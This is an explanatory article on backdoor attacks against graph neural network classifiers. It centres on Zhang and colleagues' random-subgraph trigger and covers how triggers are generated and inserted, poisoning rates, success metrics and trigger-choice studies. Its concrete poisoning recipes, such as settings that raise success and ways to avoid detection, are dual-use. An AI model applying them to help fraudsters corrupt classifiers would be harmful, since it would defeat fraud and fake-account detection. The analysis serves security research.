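# Fixed-subgraph backdoor attacks on graph neural network classifiers

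## Graph classifiers, backdoors and how attacks are scored

A fixed-subgraph backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model that sorts graphs into classes. The attacker plants one small pattern of nodes and edges, the trigger, in some of the training graphs and gives those graphs a label the attacker chooses, the target label. A model trained on this data behaves normally on ordinary graphs but tends to give the target label to any graph that contains the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) described the basic form of the attack, with fraud as the motive. For example, someone who runs a fake social-media account would like the classifier to label it genuine.

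### Graphs and graph classifiers

A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are joined by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In the graph of a social-media user, the nodes are the user and their contacts. Across the graph-classification datasets used in *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020), the average graph size ranges from about 8 nodes, for graphs of fingerprint shapes, to more than 5,700, for the call graphs of Android programs.

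If A knows B, B knows C, and C knows D, the four people form a chain-shaped graph, with a node for each person and an edge between each pair who know each other. A computer stores the graph as an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column per node, holding a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The row for B is 1, 0, 1, 0, because B knows A and C. Nodes can also have features, which are numbers that describe them, such as a code for the type of atom. When the data has no features, a common substitute is the node's degree, the number of edges it has. Zhang and colleagues used degree on all three of their datasets. The degrees in the chain are 1, 2, 2 and 1. A graph's density is the share of node pairs that have an edge. The chain has edges between three of its six possible pairs, so its density is 0.5. For *t* nodes and *e* edges, the density is 2*e* / (*t*(*t* − 1)).

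A graph neural network (GNN) turns such an object into a label in three stages. Each node first collects the values of its neighbours and combines them with its own. After one or more rounds of this, a pooling step (also called readout) merges all the node values into one representation of the whole graph, and a final layer converts that representation into a label. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, gave a widely used version of the first stage, the Graph Isomorphism Network, or GIN:

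$$h_v^{\text{new}} = \text{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big)$$

Here *h* with subscript *v* is the current value of node *v*, *N*(*v*) is the set of its neighbours, ε is an adjustable number and MLP is a small trained neural network. In this example, ε is zero and the MLP is left out. Node A has value 1 and its only neighbour has value 2, so its new value is 1 + 2 = 3. Node B gets 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. By symmetry, C gets 5 and D gets 3. Pooling by addition gives 3 + 5 + 5 + 3 = 16. If training has settled on the rule "label 1 above 20, otherwise label 0", the chain gets label 0.

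Now let A and C become acquainted, so that the graph gains one edge.

| Node | Degree in the chain | After one round | Degree with edge A–C | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum | 6 | 16 | 8 | 26 |

Adding one edge between A and C raises the pooled value from 16 to 26 and changes the label from 0 to 1. The edge raises the degrees of A and C, which are the input features, and adds each of these nodes to the other's sum. It also affects nodes it does not touch. For example, D's value rises from 3 to 4 because its neighbour C now has a higher degree.

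In this simplified model, the pooled value equals the sum of the degrees plus the sum of their squares, because a node of degree *d* contributes *d* once for itself and once for each of its *d* neighbours. The value therefore depends on how the edges are arranged as well as how many there are, which allows a pattern of edges to serve as a signal. For example, three edges give 18 in a star, where they all meet at one node, and 16 in a chain.

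Real classifiers use many numbers per node and several rounds, and after *k* rounds a node's representation reflects everything within *k* steps of it. Xu and colleagues showed that sum pooling can preserve the full collection of values, mean pooling keeps only their proportions, and max pooling ignores how often each value occurs. Mean pooling therefore tends to dilute a five-node pattern in a graph of several thousand nodes.

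Training sets the weights of all these steps. The training program repeatedly feeds in labelled graphs, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. If a pattern of edges is associated with one label in the training data, the weights come to reflect that association, whether it is a real feature of fraud or was planted by a fraudster.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained model that makes it give the target label whenever an input contains the trigger. On other inputs, the model answers as an honestly trained model would. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor*, by Yang, Li and Li (2024), splits the usual procedure into three steps: the attacker alters and relabels part of the training data, somebody trains a model on the mixture, and the attacker later activates the backdoor by presenting an input that contains the trigger.

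The idea came from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) attacked a detector of US traffic signs. They pasted a small picture (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note) onto training images of stop signs, relabelled those images as speed-limit signs, and trained one model per picture. Each model classified more than 90% of stop signs with its sticker as speed-limit signs. On clean images the models' average accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a detector trained only on clean images. The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They found groups of neurons in the networks that responded only when a sticker was present. A buyer who tests such a model on ordinary photographs is unlikely to notice the backdoor,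 because those photographs do not contain the sticker.

To apply this to graphs, the attacker also has to decide which nodes will carry the pattern. Graphs differ in size and their nodes have no fixed order, so they have no equivalent of an image's bottom right-hand corner.

An adversarial example is also an altered input that gets a wrong label, but the attacker does not interfere with training. They take a finished model and compute a change, usually a small one, that flips the label of one particular input. The edge A–C in the example above was a crude adversarial example, since it pushed the total past 20 in a model with no backdoor. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to "bugs in non-malicious models". Zhang and colleagues point out that the adversarial examples known at the time for graph classifiers needed a separately optimised change for every graph and had limited success when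 the attacker did not know the model. With a fixed trigger, the attacker chooses the pattern once, before training, and reuses it.

A backdoor attack requires tampering with training, unlike an adversarial perturbation. Backdoor attacks typically reuse one trigger across inputs, but reuse doesn't define them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes "universal" perturbations, single changes that cause a model trained without tampering to misclassify most images. Some backdoor attacks on graphs generate a new trigger for every input.

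### What the attacker may control

Backdoor attacks require control over both training and test data, and Vassilev and colleagues call them the only attacks in the literature that do. Control over test data is often easier to imagine, because the graph to be disguised represents the attacker's own account, transaction or program. Researchers assume several ways for the attacker to gain control over training data.

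The most modest assumption is that the attacker controls some of the training graphs. Zhang and colleagues imagine a company that crowdsources its training data, so a few malicious users can submit altered graphs with false labels. Control of the labels is a separate assumption, which doesn't hold if the company labels the graphs itself. The attacker must then use clean-label poisoning, in which the altered graphs keep their true labels. Vassilev and colleagues consider this setting more realistic and say it typically requires more poisoned samples.

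A stronger attacker supplies the model. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model, which lets the firm change the data, the settings of the training algorithm or the finished weights. They also considered a user who downloads a ready-made model and adapts it to a new task. Xi and colleagues extended this second case to graphs, where the attacker alters the parameters of a pre-trained GNN and releases it.

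Papers also sort attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the model's internals, and a grey-box attacker falls between the two. Vassilev and colleagues use these terms only for knowledge and list the attacker's capabilities separately, while Yang and colleagues combine knowledge and capabilities, so their black-box attacker may still alter part of the training set. The attack of Zhang and colleagues fits this second usage, because it requires no knowledge of the GNN's architecture but does require altering the training data.

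### Success rate and accuracy drop

Almost every experiment measures the attack success rate and the clean accuracy drop. The attack success rate is the share of trigger-containing test graphs that the backdoored model assigns the target label. The clean accuracy drop is a normally trained model's accuracy on unaltered test graphs minus the backdoored model's accuracy on the same graphs.

Suppose a test set holds 100 fraudulent and 100 legitimate transactions, and the attacker's target label is "legitimate". A normally trained classifier labels 180 of the 200 correctly (90%) and the backdoored one labels 174 correctly (87%), so the clean accuracy drop is 3 percentage points. The attacker then inserts the trigger into the 100 fraudulent graphs. The backdoored classifier labels 80 of them legitimate, so the attack success rate is 80%.

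Alongside these results, papers report how much the attacker changed: the poisoning rate (the share of training graphs altered, which Zhang and colleagues call poisoning intensity), the trigger size in nodes and the trigger density. If the training set in the example held 400 graphs and the attacker altered 20, the poisoning rate would be 5%.

A small accuracy drop is weaker evidence of harmlessness than it looks, because the drop is averaged over classes. In the traffic-sign experiment, the bomb sticker lowered overall accuracy by 2.9 points, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Overall accuracy can also rise, as it did with the flower sticker. Researchers can measure the change because they have a matching clean model, but a company that has only the backdoored model can check only whether its accuracy is as high as expected.

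The success rate depends on which graphs go into the denominator. If the attacker in the example also inserted the trigger into the 100 legitimate graphs, and the model classified 96 of those as legitimate, the rate would be 176 out of 200, or 88%, for the same model. Zhang and colleagues count only graphs whose true label differs from the target. Xi and colleagues divide successful trials by all trials, on a random quarter of the downstream graphs or test set, and don't say they exclude graphs already in the target class. They choose the smallest class as the target, which limits the effect, but in their collection of Windows programs that class still makes up 546 of 1,361 graphs, or 40%. One fixed trigger had a success rate of 87.2% on that collection. If the sample had the same mix of classes and every graph already in the target class kept its label, the success rate on the other graphs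 would be about 79%.

Metric names, like denominators, vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues use "backdoor accuracy" for the backdoored model's accuracy on clean graphs, which *A semantic backdoor attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023) calls "benign accuracy". In *GRAFT* (2026), which concerns GNNs that inspect circuit designs, "backdoor accuracy" means accuracy when triggers are present. The clean accuracy drop is defined more consistently. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) defines it by the same subtraction as Xi and colleagues.

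Even a well-defined success rate needs a baseline, because classifiers make mistakes without being attacked. In the example, a success rate of 80% would be a large gain for the attacker if the normally trained model already passed 10 of the 100 fraudulent transactions as legitimate, but a very small one if it already passed 75. Zhang and colleagues measured this baseline, and also tested a normally trained classifier on graphs with the trigger inserted. All the figures below are shares of graphs from outside the target class that received the target label.

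| Dataset | Unaltered graphs, clean classifier | Trigger inserted, clean classifier | Trigger inserted, backdoored classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin (illicit or licit transactions) | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Twitter (fake or genuine users) | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| COLLAB (researchers' fields) | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The three attacks reach similar rates in the last column, but they raised those rates by different amounts. On Bitcoin, four in ten illicit transactions already passed as licit with no attack, so the gain is 0.38, against 0.63 on Twitter. The middle column shows that, as in the worked example, extra edges also disturb a classifier trained on clean data. On COLLAB, which has three classes, that disturbance alone raised the rate from 0.25 to 0.52. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the classifier becoming less accurate while its errors favour the target label, which has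 the most training graphs. Poisoning the training data added a further 0.23 on COLLAB and 0.58 on Twitter.

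## The original attack: one random subgraph for every graph

Zhang and colleagues use a small random subgraph as the fixed trigger, without optimising it or fitting it to the classifier. Four settings define the attack: the trigger's size, its density, the method that generates it and the poisoning rate. Some later attacks keep much of this design. *BadImplant* (2026) plants several triggers in one model, but still uses the same kind of random generator to produce each trigger from a size and a density.

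### Two claims to be first

Zhang and colleagues posted their paper online on 19 June 2020 and called their attack the first backdoor attack on GNNs. Two days later, Xi and colleagues posted *Graph Backdoor* and made the same claim for GTA (Graph Trojaning Attack), which trains a generator to produce a separate trigger for each graph. Both groups kept the claim in their published papers, which Zhang and colleagues presented at an ACM symposium on access control in June 2021 and Xi and colleagues at the USENIX Security Symposium later that summer.

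The paper on the fixed-subgraph attack was posted two days before *Graph Backdoor*, which introduced GTA. The final version of *Graph Backdoor* describes the fixed-subgraph attack as "concurrent", which seems fair, since two days is too short for either group to have built on the other's paper. The survey by Yang and colleagues calls GTA "another pioneering research" and does not rank the two.

### What the attacker wants and can do

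The attacker can alter and relabel some training graphs but cannot influence how the company trains its GNN. They need the model to stay accurate on clean graphs, because the company may not deploy it if testing shows poor accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues set the trigger size as a fraction of the average number of nodes per graph, so an attacker copying this setting needs a rough idea of how large the other graphs are. Their experiments also give the attacker slightly more freedom than their crowdsourcing scenario would. The experiments draw the poisoned graphs at random from the whole training set, regardless of class, whereas malicious users could alter only the graphs they submit.

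### Drawing and inserting the subgraph

Zhang and colleagues reasoned that the trigger should be unique among the clean graphs. If the same pattern occurred in many ordinary graphs with other labels, the classifier would be less likely to learn to associate it with the target label. A complete subgraph, in which every pair of nodes has an edge, would often be unique, but a defender could search for complete subgraphs. They therefore chose a random subgraph. In their tests, a search for dense subgraphs rarely found it.

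The attack generates its trigger with the Erdős–Rényi model, the simplest model of a random graph. Given *t* nodes, the model adds an edge between each pair independently with probability *p*. The expected density equals *p*, so the attacker sets *p* to the trigger density they want. A draw can have somewhat more or fewer edges than expected, and the program draws again if there are none. Triggers from a generator that imitates the uneven degrees of natural networks had lower success rates.

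To insert the trigger into a graph, the attacker picks *t* of the graph's nodes at random, randomly assigns each to one node of the trigger, and replaces the edges among them with the trigger's edges. Edges from the chosen nodes to the rest of the graph stay in place, and the number of nodes does not change.

The earlier chain of four acquaintances has edges A–B, B–C and C–D. A three-node trigger might have edges 1–2 and 1–3 but no edge 2–3. If the random assignment puts A in position 1, C in position 2 and D in position 3, the attacker adds A–C and A–D, and deletes C–D because the trigger has no edge between positions 2 and 3. A–B and B–C remain because B was not chosen. The graph now has four edges, two of them from the original three.

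When a graph has fewer nodes than the trigger, the trigger replaces the entire graph. The default trigger for the Twitter data has 13 nodes, so a user's network with fewer than 13 nodes would lose all of its original structure.

After inserting the trigger into a training graph, the attacker changes the graph's label to the target label. The trigger's position and the edges around it vary from graph to graph, and only the pattern of connections among the chosen nodes stays the same.

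### The default settings in numbers

The experiments use three public datasets of ego networks, which are graphs made up of a central node and its direct contacts. The Bitcoin dataset contains 658 transactions labeled illicit or licit, each with the transactions that exchanged bitcoin with it. The Twitter dataset contains 1,481 randomly selected users labeled fake or genuine, each with their followers and the accounts they follow. COLLAB contains 5,000 researchers, each with their collaborators, and the classifier has to identify each researcher's field as high-energy physics, condensed-matter physics or astrophysics.

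The experiments use about two thirds of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. By default, the trigger size is 20% of the average number of nodes per graph, rounded up, the trigger density is 0.8, and the poisoning rate is 5%. The target label is 1, which means "licit" on Bitcoin and "genuine" on Twitter and is the largest class on COLLAB. The lower rows of the table are calculated from these settings.

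| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average nodes per graph | 11.53 | 63.10 | 73.49 |
| Average density | 0.342 | 0.523 | 0.510 |
| Training graphs | 438 | 987 | 3,321 |
| Test graphs outside the target class | 110 | 245 | 866 |
| Trigger nodes | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Node pairs in the trigger | 3 | 78 | 105 |
| Expected edges in the trigger | 2.4 | 62.4 | 84 |
| Expected pairs changed per graph | 1.8 | 38 | 52 |
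| Poisoned training graphs | 22 | 49 | 166 |

Graphs in the Twitter dataset have 63.1 nodes on average, and 20% of that is 12.6, so the trigger has 13 nodes. Thirteen nodes form 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs, and with an edge probability of 0.8 the generator produces about 62 edges on average. About 95% of draws have between 55 and 69 edges.

The attacker does not add 62 new edges, because many of the chosen nodes already know each other. A pair changes if it had an edge and the trigger has none, or if it had no edge and the trigger has one. For a graph of average density, the probability is

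$$0.523 \times 0.2 + 0.477 \times 0.8 \approx 0.49$$

Across 78 pairs, this gives about 38 changes (30 new edges and 8 deletions). A graph of 63 nodes has 1,953 pairs, so the attacker alters about 2% of them. The trigger covers a fifth of the nodes but only 4% of the pairs, and about half of those pairs already match it.

The Bitcoin trigger has only three nodes, so it can take only three shapes with at least one edge, which casts doubt on the idea of a unique trigger. The generator draws a triangle about 52% of the time, a path of two edges 39%, and a single edge with one unconnected node 10%.

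None of these would be rare in the Bitcoin graphs. The central transaction has an edge to every other node, so any edge between two of the others completes a triangle. A graph with 12 nodes and the average density has about 23 edges, of which 11 connect to the centre. The other 12 each complete a triangle, so the graph contains at least 12 triangles before the attack. Paths of two edges are also common, because the centre forms one with any two transactions that have no edge between them.

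Even on Twitter, a clean graph may contain a particular 13-node trigger by chance. There are 63 × 62 × … × 51, or about 6.5 × 10²², ways to assign the trigger's nodes to different nodes of a 63-node graph. If the graph were purely random with density 0.523, each assignment would match a given trigger of 62 edges with a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻²³, so the expected number of matches is between one and two. This is only a rough estimate, because real social networks are not purely random and people's contacts tend to form dense clusters.

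The attack on Bitcoin nonetheless raised the share of illicit transactions that pass as licit well above its level without poisoning, so the trigger doesn't have to be unique. It does make the Bitcoin graphs denser. Inserting a triangle adds about two edges to an average graph of 12 nodes, an increase of about 9%.

### How training installs the backdoor

The attack requires no change to the program the company uses to train its classifier. Zhang and colleagues used a public implementation of GIN and the usual error measure, cross-entropy. For one graph, cross-entropy equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the graph's label in the training data. Training on that graph pushes the model's score for the label up in proportion to 1 − *p*, so graphs to whose labels the model assigns a low probability have the most influence.

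The attack gives a false label to only some of the poisoned graphs. Of the 49 on Twitter, about 25 come from genuine users and already have the target label. The other 24 or so come from fake users, whom the attacker relabels as genuine. If the model gives one of these fake users a 0.1 probability of being genuine, the pull towards the target label is 0.9. For a poisoned genuine user whom the model already recognises with probability 0.9, the pull is 0.1. The model therefore probably learns the backdoor mostly from the relabelled graphs, at least early in training. On Bitcoin, only about 11 of the 438 graphs are relabelled.

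The poisoned fake users differ in most respects, so their individual features push the weights in different directions. They all contain the inserted trigger, so its effects add up over many batches. Training on the about 465 unaltered fake users, which keep their true label, counteracts any general shift towards "genuine". The model can reduce its error on both groups by learning to classify graphs with the trigger's features as "genuine" and other graphs as before.

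### How much the backdoor adds

The attack succeeded on about 86 of 110 illicit transactions in Bitcoin (a success rate of 0.78), 201 of 245 fake users in Twitter (0.82) and 650 of 866 researchers outside the target class in COLLAB (0.75). Clean accuracy dropped by 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04, respectively.

A defender would struggle to notice such drops. On the 494 clean test graphs of the Twitter dataset, a drop of 0.03 means about 15 extra errors, and an accuracy near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.02. On Bitcoin, the drop means six or seven extra errors.

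As controls, Zhang and colleagues tested a clean classifier on graphs with the trigger and the backdoored classifier on unaltered test graphs. In the second test, the target-label rate was 0.45 on Bitcoin, 0.28 on Twitter and 0.37 on COLLAB, compared with baselines of 0.40, 0.19 and 0.25. Poisoned training therefore helps some fraudsters who know nothing about the trigger. On Twitter, about 22 more of the 245 fake users passed as genuine.

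The researchers also attribute this side effect to a general loss of accuracy. On Twitter, though, the numbers better fit a drift towards the target label, with the backdoored classifier becoming more likely to label any user genuine. Errors on fake users rose by about 22, but total errors rose by only about 15, so errors on genuine users must have fallen by about 7.

The total rise includes this side effect and the trigger's effect on a clean classifier. Subtracting both leaves the part that occurs only when the classifier was trained on poisoned data and the test graph contains the trigger.

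| Dataset | Total rise over baseline | Trigger in test graphs alone | Poisoned training alone | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Twitter | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| COLLAB | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

By this calculation, the backdoor accounts for most of the attack on Twitter, somewhat more than half on Bitcoin and about a fifth on COLLAB.

Subtracting both effects is probably too strict, because a graph that would have flipped for either reason is counted twice. A more lenient measure subtracts only the effect of the trigger in test graphs, which leaves 0.27 on Bitcoin, 0.58 on Twitter and 0.23 on COLLAB. On COLLAB, the trigger alone leaves 48% of the graphs outside the target class, and poisoning moves almost half of these into it, assuming that the graphs the trigger flips by itself also flip in the full attack. On Twitter, the same calculation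 gives about three quarters. By either measure, Twitter provides by far the strongest evidence of a working backdoor, a difference that is not visible in the similar success rates on the three datasets.

Another comparison on Twitter suggests that the trigger does more than confuse the model. The backdoored classifier has an accuracy of 0.67 on clean graphs, so it labels about 331 of the 494 test users correctly. It labels 28% of ordinary fake users as genuine and the rest, about 176, as fake. The remaining 155 correct labels must be for genuine users, and the test set has 249 of those. So the classifier labels only about 62% of genuine users as genuine, but it gives that label to 82% of fake users with the trigger. Confusion alone should not make the "genuine" label more likely for these fake users than for genuine ones.

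Adding back the drop of 0.03 gives a clean accuracy of about 0.70, which is mediocre for a task with two almost equal classes, where guessing would score 0.5. We can't infer from these results how well the attack would work against a classifier that separates fake from genuine users accurately. Strong natural evidence of fraud might outweigh the trigger, or a better model might learn the trigger more easily.

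### Larger triggers, more poison and other models

The success rate rises with trigger size, trigger density and poisoning rate. When the Twitter trigger grows from 20% to 30% of the average graph size, the success rate increases from 0.82 to 0.90, and the accuracy drop stays at 0.03.

A trigger of 30% has 19 nodes instead of 13, but the number of node pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, from 78 to 171. At the same density, the attacker gains 8 percentage points by changing about 83 pairs in an average graph instead of 38, more than twice as many.

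Zhang and colleagues explain all three trends by arguing that a larger or denser trigger, or a higher poisoning rate, makes the model more likely to associate the trigger with the target label. This is the natural explanation for the poisoning rate, since changing it does not affect the test graphs, although some of the gain could still come from the drift that also helps fraudsters without the trigger. Changing the trigger's size or density does affect the test graphs, and this disturbance could also explain those two trends. A 19-node trigger would probably flip more labels in a clean classifier too. The controls described above apply to the default 13-node trigger, not the 19-node one, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 0.82 to 0.90 is due to the backdoor.

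They also attacked two other architectures, SAGPool and HGP-SL. GIN keeps every node until the final pooling step, whereas SAGPool scores the nodes and discards those with low scores before it summarises the graph. HGP-SL discards nodes and then learns new connections among those that remain. Either could discard part of the trigger, although training on poisoned graphs also favours keeping it. The attacker can use the same poisoned dataset whichever model the company trains on it. The related-work section of *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (2022) sums up the results on the three models by saying that the attack's effectiveness "heavily relies on the trigger size".

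This dependence limits how discreet the attacker can be. A small trigger changes few edges but is harder for the model to detect, while a large one requires rewiring a substantial part of the graph. *BadImplant* also warns that its small triggers may fail to poison the model, while larger ones can reduce the model's accuracy on clean graphs.

### One subgraph or a statistical signature

All of these experiments use one subgraph throughout. To test whether that matters, Zhang and colleagues repeated the Twitter attack with a new Erdős–Rényi trigger for every poisoned training graph and every test graph. The triggers had the same size and expected density, but their patterns could differ. The success rate was 0.81, compared with 0.82 for the fixed trigger, and the accuracy on clean graphs was 0.66, compared with 0.67.

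A difference of 0.01 corresponds to two or three of the 245 fake users. If we treat the two success rates as independent samples, the standard error of their difference is about 0.035, so the data would be compatible with an advantage of up to about 8 percentage points for the fixed trigger, or about 6 for the random ones. This rules out a large benefit from reusing the same subgraph, but not a small one.

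The researchers suspect that the random triggers work because they are structurally similar, and suggest that they "may be isomorphic", meaning the same except for the names of their nodes. If most of the random triggers were isomorphic, the experiment would amount to using a fixed trigger.

With 13 nodes, this is very unlikely. Isomorphic graphs must have the same number of edges, and two independent draws have the same number only about 8% of the time. They must also agree on where those edges are. For any given matching of the nodes, two draws agree on one pair with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and on all 78 pairs with probability 0.68⁷⁸. There are 13! (about 6.2 billion) ways to match up the nodes, so

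$$P(\text{isomorphic}) \le 13! \times 0.68^{78} \approx 0.0005$$

Two randomly drawn triggers have at most about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being isomorphic. The 49 poisoned graphs give 1,176 pairs of triggers, so on average fewer than one pair would be isomorphic. The suggestion would make sense for Bitcoin, where triggers have three nodes and three possible shapes and two draws would coincide about 43% of the time, but the test used Twitter.

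The broader suggestion, that the random triggers are structurally similar, is much more plausible. Every trigger has about 62 edges among 13 nodes, and each node connects to about 10 of the other 12. A model that responded to these quantities would treat all the triggers alike, whatever their exact pattern of edges.

GIN may also be unable to recognise an exact pattern, even when the trigger is fixed. For example, in both a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles, all six nodes have degree 2. In the simplified GIN from the earlier example, each node adds its own value to those of its two neighbours and gets 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so both graphs have a pooled value of 36. Further rounds and a trained network at each step don't distinguish the graphs, because every node keeps receiving the same values as every other. A GIN that starts from degrees must therefore give both graphs the same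 label, although only one contains triangles.

Most graphs are less symmetrical than these, and a GIN can often tell them apart by their nodes' degrees, neighbours' degrees and so on. In the Twitter graphs, though, the trigger determines only part of these values. In an average graph, a trigger node has about 10 edges to other trigger nodes and about 26 to the rest of the network. The outside edges differ from user to user and from one random placement to the next, which makes any distinctive pattern inside the trigger harder to recognise.

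So the model more likely learned a statistical signature, and the obvious candidate is the higher degree of the chosen nodes. On Twitter, each chosen node starts with roughly 32 edges and gains about three on average. The whole graph gains about 22 edges, or 2%, which seems too small a change to stand out by itself, since different users' networks presumably vary a lot in size and density. If the model uses degree, it probably relies on how the added edges are distributed among the nodes.

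Replacement affects nodes unevenly. A contact who knew only 2 of the other 12 chosen accounts ends up with an average of 9.6 connections among them, a gain of 7.6. The user at the centre of the network, who was connected to all 12, loses 2.4 on average. Insertion pushes both well-connected and poorly connected nodes towards the same level of connection within the trigger. *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024), which proposes ways to detect poisoned graphs, predicts instead that triggers should increase the variance of node degrees within a graph. It treats the trigger as an addition to the original degrees, but replacement also removes edges, mostly from nodes that had many, so the variance could just as well fall in this attack.

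Raised degree doesn't explain the attack in general either, because Zhang and colleagues report that the attack remains effective when the trigger is sparser than the clean graphs. Inserting a trigger of density 0.3 into an average Twitter graph would remove a net total of about 17 edges, so the model would have to associate the target label with lower degrees. A more general explanation is that the model learns whichever departure from normal connectivity the attacker supplies. This fits their observation that the success rate dips when the trigger has the same density as the graphs around it.

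Comparing fixed and random triggers doesn't show whether a model trained on a fixed trigger learns that particular subgraph or the signature it shares with other random draws, because the training and test graphs change together. A model trained on 49 different triggers has to learn what they have in common, while one trained on the same trigger 49 times could learn something narrower and reach the same success rate. Training on one fixed subgraph and then inserting fresh random draws into the test graphs would distinguish the two explanations. If success stayed near 0.8, the model would have learned the signature even from a single pattern. If it fell towards 0.28, the rate for fake users with no trigger, the particular subgraph would matter.

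*Motif-Backdoor* (2022) also criticizes most earlier attacks, including this one, for not explaining how a trigger's structure relates to its effect. Even without an explanation, the Twitter result is useful to an attacker, who could draw a new subgraph for each graph while barely reducing the success rate. A defender who looked for one repeated pattern in the training data would then not find one.

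## Choosing the subgraph, its position and the graphs to poison

On the Twitter dataset, fresh random triggers worked about as well as one fixed trigger, but those triggers all came from the same generator at the same density. An attacker who uses a single trigger throughout can change the success rate much more by choosing another kind of subgraph, placing it on other nodes or poisoning other graphs.

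### Generators and density

Zhang and colleagues compared their Erdős–Rényi triggers with triggers from two generators that imitate real networks. The small-world model arranges the nodes in a ring, joins each to its *k* nearest neighbours, and then moves one end of each edge to a random node with a set probability (0.8 in these tests). The preferential-attachment model starts with *k* unconnected nodes and adds the others one by one. It joins each new node to *k* existing nodes, with a higher probability of choosing those that already have many edges, so a few nodes end up with far more edges than the rest.

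Erdős–Rényi triggers had the highest success rates. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the other triggers work less well because they look more like ordinary parts of the clean graphs. This explanation fits preferential-attachment triggers better than small-world ones, because little of the small-world model's original ring survives at a rewiring probability of 0.8. All three edges of a triangle in the ring stay in place less than 1% of the time.

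The generators also differed in density. The comparison aimed for a density of 0.4 instead of the default 0.8, because preferential attachment gives a trigger of *t* nodes only *k*(*t* − *k*) edges, which is at most a little over half of all pairs. For the 13-node Twitter trigger, 0.4 means about 31 edges. The formula for preferential attachment rounds *k* up to 4, giving 36 edges and a density of 0.46. The small-world formula gives *k* = 5, but 13 nodes cannot all have exactly five neighbours, because the degrees would add up to an odd number. A program that uses four neighbours instead produces 26 edges, and one that uses six produces 39.

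These differences could matter, because the effect of a trigger's density depends on the graphs around it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues randomly deleted edges from the Twitter graphs to produce versions with average densities between 0.1 and 0.5, then attacked each version with a trigger of density 0.3. The success rate tended to fall as the graphs became denser, with a local dip where their density matched the trigger's. They attribute the dip to a GNN having more trouble distinguishing the trigger from other subgraphs when the densities match.

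The expected changes to a 63-node graph help to interpret this result.

| Density of the graph | Edges before insertion | Pairs changed | Net change in edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 195 | 27 | +16 (8%) |
| 0.3 | 586 | 33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 977 | 39 | −16 (1.6%) |

The number of changed pairs rises with density, so it cannot explain why the success rate falls. The net change in edges is a better explanation. It is large relative to the number of edges in a sparse graph and small relative to the number in a dense one. When the trigger and the graph have the same density, the trigger still changes about 33 pairs, but the number of edges stays the same on average. The classifier's only input features are degrees, so it then loses one of the simplest signals it could use.

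The dip may also explain part of the poor result for preferential attachment, because those triggers have a density of 0.46, which is closer to the Twitter graphs' 0.52 than the Erdős–Rényi triggers' 0.40 is. A trigger with a matching density does not form an unusually dense or sparse patch, which is useful to an attacker who wants to avoid detection, but the match lowers the success rate.

### Choosing a pattern by its frequency

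A motif is a small subgraph that occurs in a type of network significantly more often than in random graphs. *Motif-Backdoor* applies the word more loosely to all eight connected patterns of three or four nodes, including some that the data does not contain. The three-node patterns are the path and the triangle. The four-node patterns are the path, the star, the ring, the triangle with one extra node attached, the ring with one diagonal, and the complete subgraph.

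The researchers count these patterns in every graph with Orca, a program for counting small subgraphs, and average the counts separately for the target class and the other classes. In DBLP_v1, a dataset of 19,456 graphs from a computer-science bibliography, the average graph in the target class contains 19.4 complete four-node subgraphs but no examples of two sparser four-node patterns. A complete subgraph includes the edges of every other pattern, so Orca must count each group of four nodes only as the pattern that matches all its edges. For example, four people who all know each other count once, as a complete subgraph, and are not also counted as a ring.

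The researchers tested which patterns make good triggers by trying each one at random positions on four datasets and three GNNs. The clearest case is NCI1, a dataset of 4,110 molecules that chemists screened for activity against cancer cells. The researchers found no instances in NCI1 of the five patterns that contain a triangle or a ring of four. All five had higher success rates as triggers than the three patterns that do occur, the two paths and the star. The researchers derived three preferences from such results, in descending order of priority: a pattern that is absent from the data, one that is more common in the target class than elsewhere, and one with more edges.

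On NCI1, however, rare patterns also tend to have more edges. The five absent patterns have three to six edges, and the others have two or three. The number of edges alone doesn't explain the results, because the triangle did better than the four-node path and star, which also have three edges. But the triangle is also denser, since it has the same number of edges on fewer nodes, so density or rarity could explain that difference.

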